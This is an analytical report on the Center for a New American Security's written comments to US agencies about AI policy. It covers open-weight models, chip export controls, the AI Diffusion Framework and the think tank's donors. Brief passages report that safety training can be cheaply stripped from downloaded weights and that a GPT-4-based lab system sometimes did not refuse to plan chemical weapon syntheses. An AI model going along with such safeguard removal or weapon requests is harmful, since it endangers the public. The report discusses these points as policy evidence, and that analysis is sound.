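# CNAS Comments to US Agencies on AI Policy

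## CNAS and the federal comment process

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a national security think tank in Washington, DC. Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded it in 2007. According to CNAS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it employs 45 to 50 people and had an operating budget of $13.6 million in fiscal year 2023. Between July 2023 and December 2025, its researchers sent US federal agencies at least nine written comments on artificial intelligence, on subjects including downloadable AI models, chip exports and data centre sites.

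CNAS has seven research programmes, and the Technology and National Security Program writes most of the AI comments. The Energy, Economics and Security Program contributes to those about the chip trade. A March 2025 filing to the White House had eight authors, two of them from the Defense Program. The AI Safety and Stability Project, a multi-year effort that spans the programmes, has also contributed.

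### How agencies ask, and what they owe in return

Agencies invite comments through notices in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Anyone may respond, often by uploading a document to regulations.gov, where the agency normally publishes it. The kind of notice determines what the agency must then do with the comments.

An agency usually issues a request for comment (RFC) or a request for information (RFI), which work alike, before it has drafted anything. It lists questions and uses the answers to write a report, a plan or the terms of a programme. In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked about AI models that anyone can download. President Biden had ordered the department to consult the public and report back, and NTIA promised to use the responses in that report. In October 2025 the International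 Trade Administration (2025), another Commerce agency, issued a request about the American AI Exports Program, a Trump administration scheme to sell American AI systems abroad. CNAS researchers replied with *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (CNAS, 2025).

No general statute requires an agency to respond to the comments it receives through such a request. The agency may also use ideas from them without credit. When the White House collected comments for its AI Action Plan in 2025, the Institute for Progress's submission included a notice that the government could reuse its contents "without attribution" (IFP, 2025). A commenter whose idea appears in the final plan may have no way to show where it came from.

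A proposed rule is further along, because the agency publishes the text it means to turn into law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that writes and enforces export controls, published one on 11 September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). The rule would have required companies building very large AI models or computing clusters to report to BIS every quarter on their activities, plans for the next six months, security measures and safety test results. BIS gave the public until 11 October to comment. Commenters with business secrets could file both a confidential and a public version.

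The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs most proposed rules. It requires the agency to consider the relevant material it receives and explain the basis and purpose of the final rule. The Supreme Court restated in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that an agency must consider and respond to significant comments. A court may strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection, but an agency that answers the objection with adequate reasons may go ahead even if most commenters were opposed.

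An agency that issues an interim final rule makes binding law first and takes comments afterwards. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) used this form for the AI Diffusion Framework, which set worldwide terms for access to advanced AI chips and certain models. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025), a law firm's note to clients. Companies had until 15 May to comply, and comments were due the same day. Ordinarily, an agency addresses the comments if it later makes the rule permanent. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from the comment requirements of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 and from court review under it, so BIS asks for comments on chip rules largely by choice.

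On 29 April 2025, CNAS researchers responded to the invitation with *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025), urging the new administration to keep the rule's security objectives whatever it did with the rest. On 13 May, two days before the comment period closed, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised a replacement, as Morrison Foerster recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

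That episode clearly illustrates that comments are only advice. Agencies do not tally them, and a thousand identical letters carry no more legal weight than one. A comment has more influence when it offers evidence the agency lacks or raises an objection the agency would have to answer in court. Most of the CNAS filings answered requests for information or concerned export controls, so CNAS mostly lacked that legal leverage and had to persuade the agencies.

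One filing falls under a different procedure, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. Under it, the Commerce Secretary investigates whether imports threaten national security and may invite outside information and advice. The president then decides whether to act, for instance with tariffs.

### Weights, compute and the frontier

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and whoever holds them can run and alter the model. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and offers access through a website or programming interface, where it can filter requests and cut off users. Developers cannot take back weights they have released, which is a central point in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (Withers, 2024).

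Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. Engineers measure training compute in floating point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

"Frontier model" usually means a model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The earliest of the nine filings, sent to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), defines the term more narrowly. *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"* (Fist, Depp and Withers, 2023) limits it to general-purpose models so capable that they carry a real risk of serious damage to the public or to the country's security. This definition is hard to apply because a regulator would have to know that a model is dangerous before knowing whether the rules cover it. Fist, Depp and Withers conceded that nobody had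 a reliable way to tell from a model's design whether it was dangerous.

As a stopgap, they proposed a threshold based on training compute. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts, and the same number can be used to identify which data centres could produce such a model. They also conceded that as algorithms improve, a given capability needs less compute each year, so dangerous models would fall below a fixed threshold. They wanted a threshold that officials could adjust, backed by risk assessments of individual models. BIS faced the same problem in its 2024 proposal, which combined a minimum size of tens of billions of parameters (weights) with a test of performance on dangerous tasks. BIS expected to keep updating these technical conditions.

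As evidence of danger in 2023, Fist and colleagues cited researchers who had set MegaSyn, an AI tool for discovering medicines, to look for molecules that harm the nervous system. It found tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons. But MegaSyn was a specialist chemistry tool, so the case does little to support rules for general-purpose models. A more relevant example they cited was a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that could remotely control an automated laboratory. It planned and ran experiments, and in some cases did not refuse requests to work out syntheses of illegal drugs and chemical weapons.

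They therefore recommended that Congress create a regulator for frontier AI with power to enforce minimum standards. Data centres able to train frontier models should, they argued, meet security requirements and verify who is renting large amounts of compute, a "know-your-customer" duty borrowed from banking. In the meantime, the government could make good safety practice a condition of its contracts with AI and cloud companies.

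### The filings

The table's remaining sources are three CNAS filings. *Response to Request For Comment* (2024) answered an NTIA inquiry into data centres. *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues, 2025) gave the White House 17 recommendations under five headings. *Securing America's AI Future* (2025), by Caleb Withers and Spencer Michaels, addressed federal research.

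The dates are those on which CNAS published each filing on its website, so a date after the agency's deadline does not mean the filing was late. NTIA's *National Security and Open Weight Models* gives a deadline of 27 March 2024 for comments on open weights, and the CNAS page is dated 4 April. For the exports programme, the legal news site Mondaq gives a deadline of 13 December 2025, three days before the CNAS page appeared. Several of the pages carry only a summary or excerpts, with the full filing as a download.

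| Agency | Question asked | Authors | CNAS publication date | Main recommendation or subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSTP | What should national AI priorities be? | Fist and colleagues | 20 July 2023 | Create a regulator for frontier AI; check who rents large-scale compute |
| NTIA | What are the risks and benefits of open-weight models? | Withers | 4 April 2024 | Weigh releases against the US lead over China; be most cautious with the most advanced models |
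| NTIA | How can data centres grow securely? | CNAS experts | 14 November 2024 | Speed up energy permits; set security standards in proportion to risk |
| OSTP | What should the AI Action Plan contain? | Chilukuri and colleagues | 17 March 2025 | Promote American AI while protecting chips and models from adversaries |
| BIS | How should the AI Diffusion Framework change? | CNAS experts | 29 April 2025 | Keep the security objectives; act on chip smuggling and remote access |
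| Commerce Department | Do imports of chips and chipmaking equipment threaten national security? | Gertz and Withers | 2025 | Semiconductor imports and national security |
| Energy Department | How should AI data centres use the department's land? | Withers, Egan and Michaels | 2025 | Maintain the US lead in AI data centres |
| OSTP | What should the federal AI research plan fund? | Withers and Michaels of CNAS | 23 June 2025 | Fund work that companies have little commercial reason to do |
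| International Trade Administration | How should the AI Exports Program work? | CNAS experts | 16 December 2025 | Concentrate on "swing markets"; keep strict chip controls on China |

Withers is a named author of six of the nine comments, so any consistency across them may reflect one analyst's views as much as a shared CNAS outlook.

In April 2026, Kilcrease and Gertz submitted *Public Comments Submitted in Response to USTR Initiation of Section 301 Investigations* to the US Trade Representative. It covers Chinese excess capacity and mature chips, which are trade rather than AI issues. No CNAS filing was found on the 2024 BIS reporting proposal, the 2024 proposal to make cloud providers identify foreign customers, the 2022 and 2023 chip rules, or any 2026 request for comment on AI.

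### Whose views, and whose money

CNAS takes no institutional positions on policy, and its standing statement says that authors alone are responsible for the content of their publications. Kilcrease and Gertz's version adds the words "including public comments", making clear that the policy covers filings. The wording of the filings can obscure this. Chilukuri and colleagues opened by saying that CNAS "welcomes the opportunity to provide input", and the Diffusion Framework comments use "we endorse" without naming anyone in the summary. An official skimming the docket could easily mistake either for CNAS's own view. Under the policy, though, two CNAS filings may contradict each other without any change in the organisation's position.

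The same statement rules out lobbying, but a think tank can press an agency quite hard on a rule and still accurately say that it does not lobby. The tax rules for American charities define lobbying as an attempt to influence legislation, which does not include actions by executive agencies. The federal law on lobbyist registration also exempts replies to a Federal Register notice that invites public comment.

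Many of CNAS's donors have a stake in the answers. CNAS publishes its supporters by size of gift, and its list for October 2023 to September 2024 includes these:

| Gift | AI, chip, cloud and philanthropic donors |
|---|---|
| $500,000 and above | Amazon, Microsoft, Open Philanthropy, Carnegie Corporation of New York |
| $250,000 to $499,999 | Google, Eric Schmidt (Google's former chief executive) |
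| $100,000 to $249,999 | Amazon Web Services, Meta, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Semiconductor Industry Association |
| $50,000 to $99,999 | Intel, Palantir |
| $25,000 to $49,999 | Apple, Scale AI, Korea Semiconductor Industry Association |

OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. Defence contractors and government bodies, American and foreign, are.

Two of the foundations have paid specifically for work on AI. Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned in part with catastrophic risks, recommended a grant of $5,149,398 over three years for CNAS's work on AI policy and governance. That averages about $1.7 million a year, roughly an eighth of the 2023 budget. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Center for a New American Security* (2024) records a two-year grant for a project on US-China competition in emerging technologies, including unofficial dialogues with China and Russia on military AI.

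The best-known criticism of CNAS's funding predates all nine filings. Responsible Statecraft's *American primacy on the menu for big industry donors at CNAS* (2021) summarised a report in which the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, questioned whether CNAS was publishing work that directly promoted its donors' interests. According to the article, CNAS was not always open about who pays for what, and at least 16 of its former affiliates were in the Biden administration. Responsible Statecraft is the magazine of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint.

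No direct reply from CNAS was found, but its donor policy gives a general answer. CNAS accepts each gift with a letter stating that it keeps full control over any content the money supports. It turns down most anonymous gifts and refuses money from social-welfare organisations engaged mainly in politics. However, companies in its Corporate Partnership Program get access to its experts and can take part in "select research initiatives".

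CNAS's AI filings do not consistently follow its donors' interests. Nvidia publicly attacked the Diffusion Framework, while the CNAS researchers endorsed its core security objectives. Customer checks would burden Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but all three would gain from faster permits for data centres and federal help in selling AI abroad. A regulator for frontier AI also fits Open Philanthropy's concern with catastrophic risk. The acceptance letters guard against donors editing a text, but do less to prevent subtler effects, such as influence over which questions CNAS can afford to staff. Outsiders have little evidence to check for these effects because the annual donor list does not match gifts to projects.

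## The 2024 comment on open-weight models

The NTIA inquiry concerned open-weight versions of "dual-use foundation models", a term from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA's February 2024 notice, set out nine groups of questions, including what "open" should mean, how long open models take to match closed ones, how their risks and benefits compare, and what the government could do. NTIA received 332 comments, including one from Caleb Withers of CNAS.

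### Would open models fall further behind?

Withers expected open models to have growing trouble keeping up with closed ones, for four reasons.

The first was cost. More spending on training had driven most of the progress in AI, and he expected the price of training a leading model to pass $1 billion within a few years. Few labs could afford that, especially if they gave the model away. His example was the French company Mistral, which had released the weights of its earlier flagship models but offered Mistral Large only online. Mistral's chief executive asked the public for "a little patience", since having 1,500 Nvidia H100 chips limited what the company could do.

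Labs were also becoming more secretive. Google had published the transformer, the design behind all the leading language models, in 2017, but the makers of GPT-4, Gemini and Claude 3 disclosed little about how they built them. Data was a third obstacle. Early models learned from public text that any rival could collect, but by 2024 good text was running short and labs were turning to private, purchased or machine-generated material. Finally, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had started selling cheaper and faster versions of their models, which reduced a traditional advantage of open models.

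Other commenters disagreed about how large the gap was and how it was changing. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report from the inquiry, quotes several of them. The Center for AI Policy put the lag at about 18 months and the company Unlearn.AI at six months to a year. Stability AI, which releases open models, said open developers had needed about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2 but only eight to rival GPT-3.5. Meta thought nobody could give a general estimate.

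The gap has since narrowed. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, which performed about as well on mathematics and coding tests. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. As of late 2026, the best open models are Chinese and still some months behind. Mistral also turned out to be a poor example, because it released the weights of Mistral Large's successor for research use in July 2024.

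Withers was right that costs would rise and that the leading American labs would stay secretive. But his forecast depended on whether companies like Meta and Mistral would keep paying for models they gave away, and he gave little weight to Chinese companies doing the same. DeepSeek put the cost of chip time for the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, at about $5.6 million, excluding all earlier research. Developers can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which eases the shortage of data and gets around some of the secrecy. Withers wrote only that the factors he cited "may contribute" to a wider gap.

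### What a developer gives up

Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer can no longer filter requests, watch for misuse or cut that user off. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but Withers pointed out that this mostly leaves the underlying ability in place, and that anyone with the weights can cheaply reverse the training. In one experiment cited by NTIA, researchers removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, without hurting its performance. A technique invented later could also bring out a dangerous ability in a model that has already been released, and the developer could not recall the weights.

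Users can add abilities to an open-weight model as well as remove its safeguards. In early 2024, Withers thought AI had not yet produced sophisticated cyberattacks partly because little of the relevant training data, such as working exploits and records of how hackers developed them, was public. State hacking agencies have their own data of this kind. He wanted the US government to assess regularly whether adversaries held private datasets that could make a leading model dangerous. This is one of the better points in the filing, because a developer cannot test before release how its model would behave after training on data the developer does not have.

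Closed models have weaknesses too. As NTIA noted, users can trick them into giving forbidden answers, and some companies let customers fine-tune them (train them further) online. With a closed model, though, the company can still see what is happening and respond.

Withers granted that open weights have benefits. Researchers can study how a model's inner workings shape its behaviour, and developers can adapt it to specialised tasks. Customers can run it on their own machines, which keeps their data private and protects them if a supplier withdraws the product. He added that users without the training data remain at a disadvantage to the developer, and that the largest models do not fit on consumer hardware.

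NTIA had also asked whether the history of open-source software held lessons for model weights. Open-source software is usually defended as more secure because more people can read the code, then find and fix its flaws. Withers thought this argument applied only in part to models. A flaw in ordinary software mostly endangers its users, who want it fixed. With a powerful model, the danger may come from the user, and openness makes it easier for that user to remove the safeguards. Humans also can't read weights. Outsiders can find weaknesses in an open model, and access to the weights seems to help them find particularly strong attacks, but they usually have no straightforward way to fix the weaknesses they find.

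### Do open weights get around chip controls?

Withers's most pointed claim concerned China. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and he argued that open weights "effectively circumvent these controls". The argument runs like this:

1. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of advanced chips.
2. Export controls limit how many of those chips Chinese labs can get, and therefore which models they can train.
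3. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the result of the training without needing the chips that did it.
4. Chinese labs can therefore obtain models that they could not have trained, or could not have afforded to.
5. Keeping such models out of China was one of the purposes of the controls, so releasing the weights undermines them.

For the last point, he cited the 2023 update to the chip rules, in which BIS named dual-use foundation models among the systems that motivated the restrictions.

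The main weakness is that a model needs chips to run as well as to train. NTIA acknowledged in a note to its report that how much compute a download saves depends on how much the user then runs the model. A common rule of thumb helps estimate the saving. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text, while running the model takes about two per parameter for each token it processes. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens therefore takes about 6*ND* operations, enough to run it on about 3*D* tokens.

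Meta trained the largest Llama 2 model on 2 trillion tokens, so downloading the model instead of training it saves as much compute as using it to process 6 trillion tokens. An intelligence agency with 10,000 analysts, each using 10,000 tokens a day, would need more than 160 years to process that many. A consumer service with 100 million users, each using the same amount, would need six days.

So the claim is strong for a small military or intelligence user, the kind that most worries the officials who wrote the controls. It is much weaker for a country trying to put AI into every business and phone, because a shortage of chips would still hold it back. Newer models that reason at length or work as agents use far more tokens per task, so chips matter more once a model has been downloaded.

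The argument also assumes that Chinese labs lack an equally good model of their own. Withers's own evidence weakened this assumption somewhat, since he reported that leading Chinese labs had used the published architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to train models that performed about as well. Chinese labs therefore had enough chips to build models at that level, and downloading Llama would have saved them money but not given them a capability they couldn't develop themselves. Withers recognised that knowledge of how to build a model can matter for longer than any one set of weights. He noted that releasing weights necessarily reveals a model's architecture, but developers can also publish their designs and training methods without releasing weights, which a rule about weights alone would not prevent.

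### Staying slightly ahead of China

Withers suggested that, while the US lead lasted, the United States could encourage the spread of American models "near or slightly ahead of Chinese equivalents" and discourage the spread of the most advanced ones. He did not propose ending American open releases. If good American models are freely available, Chinese developers have less reason to build their own, and the United States may want to encourage them to depend on American models.

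Withers's strategy keeps new American open models slightly more capable than the best model Chinese developers already have, and keeps the best American models out of their reach. The limit on open models therefore rises as Chinese models improve. An American release helps Chinese developers only to the extent that it is more capable than their best model.

In early 2024, when American models had a clear lead, the ceiling was low enough to discourage some releases. Once Chinese open models overtake American ones, every existing American open model falls below the ceiling. American companies could then release a better open model than any they had published before without giving China much. The strategy would still discourage releases between *C* and *F*, but that range is narrow if Chinese models are only months behind the frontier.

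Chinese labs can build on each American release, which under this strategy justifies a stronger release next time, so the American lead lasts only if the most advanced American models improve at least as fast as Chinese ones. Officials would also have to know how good Chinese models are, including unreleased ones. If Chinese models get close enough to the American frontier, "slightly ahead of Chinese equivalents" and "most advanced" describe the same models, and the strategy recommends both encouraging and discouraging their release. Withers avoided this contradiction by making the suggestion conditional on an American lead. The hope that Chinese developers will depend on American open models fades before Chinese models reach the frontier, because those developers have little reason to rely on models worse than their own.

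### The marginal-risk objection

Other commenters thought the case for caution lacked evidence. Twenty-one researchers, writing in a personal capacity, argued in Stanford HAI's *Request for Comment on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) that NTIA should look at marginal risk, which they defined as the risk an open model adds to that already posed by closed models and older technologies such as search engines. If a would-be attacker can find the same instructions on Wikipedia, withholding a model's weights does not make anyone safer.

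They proposed a five-part assessment: describe the threat, establish what attacks and defences already exist, gather evidence of the added risk, consider how well defences could adapt, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. They then applied it to published research on seven dangers, including phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons. They found a persuasive case for only one of the seven, child sexual abuse material, where a 2023 analysis had shown a real added risk. In their own preliminary assessments, they rated the added risk low for automated discovery of software flaws and considerable for non-consensual intimate images.

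This is a serious challenge to general warnings about misuse, and Withers himself wrote that claims about open models should be tested empirically where possible. It weakens his argument about China less, because none of the seven dangers involves a rival state catching up, and a Chinese lab cannot get a frontier model from a search engine. The marginal-risk approach can still be applied to China, where the marginal benefit of an American release is the *U* − *C* of the previous section. That benefit was probably positive in 2024, which supports Withers's concern, but it was close to zero once Chinese open models led, which largely removes the concern.

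NTIA acknowledged a limit to this approach. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence strong enough to justify a restriction may arrive only after the dangerous weights are out. That is a reason to act earlier. In its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), the advocacy group Center for AI Policy recommended better forecasting of when highly capable AI might arrive and wanted to prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. It took a firmer position than Withers, who spoke of discouraging releases and tied the threshold to China's progress. A fixed ban on high-risk weights would protect against terrorists and criminals regardless of China's progress, but it would not bind foreign developers, who could release equally dangerous models.

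### NTIA's answer

NTIA published its report on 30 July 2024. The agency considered restricting open weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting openness, and chose monitoring. It concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and keep the ability to act, including by restricting access to some models.

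In an appendix, NTIA gives a purely illustrative example of how this might work for weapons. Officials would ask how much training a person needs to build a weapon with a model's help, from a doctorate down to none, and how hard the materials are to buy. If someone with a master's degree could succeed using lightly regulated supplies, the government would consider restricting either the model weights or the materials.

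The plan depends on what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability appearing in a closed model and in an open one. Officials can use that time to study the closed model and decide what to do. The plan looks feasible if the lag is 18 months, as the Center for AI Policy estimated. If it is about three months, an agency would have to test a model, agree on the danger and impose a restriction in less time than most agencies take to write a rule. NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them.

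NTIA shared much of Withers's concern about China. It warned that open weights could let rival countries avoid the effect of chip controls and speed up their military research, but it judged the size of the effect unknown. It also saw a geopolitical benefit that Withers had not stressed, since other countries may build on American open models, if these are available, instead of on a competitor's.

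NTIA cited Withers's comment at least twice. In one note, it credits "Center for a New American Security" with the observation about Chinese labs copying Llama's design, although CNAS takes no institutional positions. In the other, it quotes his remark that the best coding models come from the most capable general-purpose ones. Withers used that remark to show how further training could make a model more dangerous, but NTIA placed it among notes about uses in medicine and science.

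*The White House's plan for open models*, an Interconnects newsletter commentary on the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, called the NTIA report far more positive about open models than Biden's executive order but limited in its power to set the agenda. The monitoring programme was only a recommendation, which other agencies did not have to carry out.

### After Chinese models took the lead

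In their joint March 2025 filing on the Action Plan, Chilukuri and colleagues, including Withers, asked the government to keep assessing the risks of open-weight models and to be able to protect highly sensitive capabilities "if they do materialize". This is close to NTIA's position and milder than discouraging the release of the most advanced models.

The same filing proposed that the US government, alone or with private partners, run a system for quickly removing censorship from Chinese open models. The authors evidently expected people outside China to use these models. Withers had treated it as a danger that anyone with the weights can undo restrictions the developer trained into a model, but this proposal relies on the same ability.

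Withers returned to the subject in July 2025 in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary on the finished Action Plan. He wrote that Chinese open-weight models were by then "besting US models in capabilities and usage" and that reversing this should be the current geostrategic priority. He also quoted NTIA's refusal to rule out future restrictions and said the new plan arguably left that option open.

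Withers wrote in 2024 that open weights do not especially favour US security, and a year later he wanted the country to get better at making open-weight models. Most of this apparent reversal comes from a change in the facts. His 2024 strategy already allowed American releases up to slightly above the Chinese level, and that level had since risen past anything American companies had released openly. He left open the possibility of restrictions both times.

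Some of the difference, however, is in the reasoning. The 2024 strategy would permit stronger American open models in these conditions, but it gives no reason to prioritize them. Prioritizing them requires caring about whose models the rest of the world uses, and Withers's 2024 answers dealt mainly with what adversaries could gain. His mention of "usage" in 2025 suggests that he by then gave more weight to the benefit NTIA had identified.

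### The 2026 industry letter

The American debate over restrictions continued into 2026. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is a copy of an open letter dated 24 July and signed by more than 200 companies and other organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, but not Anthropic. The signatories urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to give startups and researchers more access to computing power. They also defended distillation as a normal technique and asked the government to deal with unlawful copying of closed models through narrower measures.

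The signatories conceded Withers's central point, that a developer cannot control how its weights are used once it releases them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they drew a different conclusion. They argued that defenders need models of comparable strength because attackers already use advanced AI, and that many independent teams will find and fix more weaknesses than a few companies can. This argument relies on the comparison with open-source software that Withers considered only partly sound. The comparison holds for flaws that defenders can repair before attackers exploit them. It is weaker for biological weapons, because a defender with the same model may still need months to produce a vaccine.

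Several of the signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, are also on CNAS's 2023–24 donor list, so Withers's 2024 advice went against a position that some of CNAS's funders hold. In practice, some of them follow a policy close to his. OpenAI and Google both release open-weight models but keep their most capable ones closed.

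## The 2025 comments on chips, data centres and AI exports

In worrying about open weights, Withers assumed that export controls keep Chinese labs short of advanced chips. The United States already required a licence to sell such chips to China, but smugglers could buy them in other countries, and Chinese companies could use the internet to rent chips located there. So in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS extended the licence requirement to most of the world through the AI Diffusion Framework.

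### How the Framework worked

The rule sorted countries into three groups. Companies could ship chips freely to 18 allies and partners. BIS would normally refuse licences for exports to countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. Most other countries, including India, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), were in a middle group. BIS would presume approval for each of these countries until it had received a fixed allocation of chips, and would refuse further licences after that, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

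BIS measured allocations in total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. Each middle-group country could import 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A buyer could purchase up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and data centre companies that met security conditions could apply for permission to build beyond the allocations.

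A second control covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Companies needed authorisation to send those weights to a broad set of countries, but American and allied companies could still send their own anywhere except the embargoed countries. BIS exempted open-weight models and any closed model less capable than the best open one. The control also applied to weights that a foreign company had trained abroad on advanced chips made with American technology.

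The caps alone could not have stopped a country from training a model at the rule's own threshold of 10^26 operations. An H100 running at 40% of its peak performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so a country that put its whole allocation of 50,000 into one cluster could have reached the threshold in 58 days.

### Five objectives

The CNAS researchers endorsed the rule's security aims in their April 2025 comments but had reservations about its design. They asked the Trump administration to pursue five objectives whether or not it kept the rule:

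1. Keep treating compute as a key to leadership in AI.
2. Stop the smuggling of chips to China.
3. Prevent competitors from overtaking the United States, while letting small quantities of chips spread easily.
4. Stop adversaries from training frontier models through the cloud.
5. Develop American AI products for foreign markets and promote them.

They took the first four from the Framework and added the fifth.

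Later estimates support the first objective. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cited an Institute for Progress estimate that the United States would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei. Despite this lead of more than forty to one in new chips, the best Chinese models are only months behind, partly because Chinese companies don't depend on Huawei alone. That is why smuggling and cloud access were on the list.

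CNAS researchers had worked on chip smuggling since at least October 2023, when Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald published a report on it. A CNAS (2024) comment to BIS on the 2023 chip rules cited their work. That comment brings the number of known CNAS filings on AI to at least ten. By April 2025 the researchers were warning that even a short pause in controls could let Chinese buyers stockpile chips. They also wanted any revised rule to match what officials could enforce, and BIS was badly placed to enforce the existing rule. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast transcript about the rule, Jimmy Goodrich compared checking data centres without knowing where they all were to looking for a needle in a haystack.

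*The AI Diffusion Framework*, a commentary from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argued that the caps might push middle-group countries towards Chinese technology. Malaysia, one of those countries, had been on course to become the world's third-largest data centre country by 2026. The CNAS researchers shared some of this concern and proposed balancing the restrictions with an effort to show foreign governments what they would gain from working with the United States.

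They proposed keeping "cap-like restrictions" only on countries able to leapfrog the US lead, and named the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Both have the money and energy to build on a scale that few other middle-group countries could match. Capping a country that was never going to buy 50,000 H100s would cause offence without preventing anything, so narrowing the caps would have eased both the diplomatic and enforcement problems. But a limit aimed at two friendly governments is more pointed than one that applies to most of the world. The Trump administration instead negotiated with both, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, in effect a cap set deal by deal.

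### A Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia

Suppose a Chinese company rents 25,000 H100s from a data centre in Malaysia. At 40% of peak speed, the chips perform 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 operations in 10^7 seconds, or 116 days. The company then copies the trained model's weights to China.

A ban on exporting chips to China does not cover any of this, because the chips never go to China. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009 that export controls do not cover selling computing capacity through the cloud. The ban would matter only if the company tried to buy the chips. Since November 2023, a Chinese company's subsidiaries have needed a licence to buy them, wherever they operate.

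The weight control takes effect at the end of training. Because the company trained its model on chips made with American technology, it would need a licence to send the weights to China, and BIS would almost certainly refuse. But the company could stay under the threshold by stopping training after 104 days, at 9 × 10^25 operations. It could also publish the weights, as leading Chinese labs often do, since the rule exempted open models. The control would also be difficult to enforce, because a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive.

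The CNAS researchers preferred to keep the weight control, but they offered a fallback in case the administration dropped it. BIS could license chips for foreign data centres on condition that the operators verify the identity of anyone using frontier levels of compute. This know-your-customer check would identify the company when it asked for 25,000 chips, whatever it planned to do with the weights. The licence would also have to require operators to refuse or report such customers, because an identity check alone would not stop them. The company could also evade the check by using a front company. In CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), Janet Egan and James Sanders point to Huawei, which likely used a company called Sophgo to obtain nearly three million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

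In this example, the fallback works better than the control the researchers preferred, because it applies before training starts and does not depend on how much compute the final model took to train.

Chinese companies were already renting chips abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. BIS had the power to restrict such rentals by attaching conditions to chip licences, as the CNAS researchers suggested, but had not used it.

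### The 10^26 threshold in 2026

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of those models advanced the frontier, and the weight control would have missed them if it had survived with its original threshold. Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high, so officials relying on those estimates could have been wrong about which models the rule covered.

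The Framework had a way to relax the control as open models improved, but no equivalent way to tighten it as developers learned to do more with less compute. Fist and colleagues had warned in 2023 that a fixed threshold would have this problem. In its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, told BIS to consider algorithmic progress and workloads other than the initial training run.

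Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so the CNAS researchers' first objective remains reasonable even though the threshold does not. A lab uses chips to run experiments, generate training data and serve customers, and a count of the operations in one training run can leave out most of that computing. A limit on how many chips a customer rents would cover it.

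### Cato's case against limits

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, shared the goal of American leadership and opposed barriers to the spread of American models. In its comment, it argued that users around the world supply data that improves the models, and that their payments fund further research. "Any limit represents a limit on training data", it wrote. It also cited pledges of $1 trillion in AI investment over four years, which companies would need global revenue to recoup.

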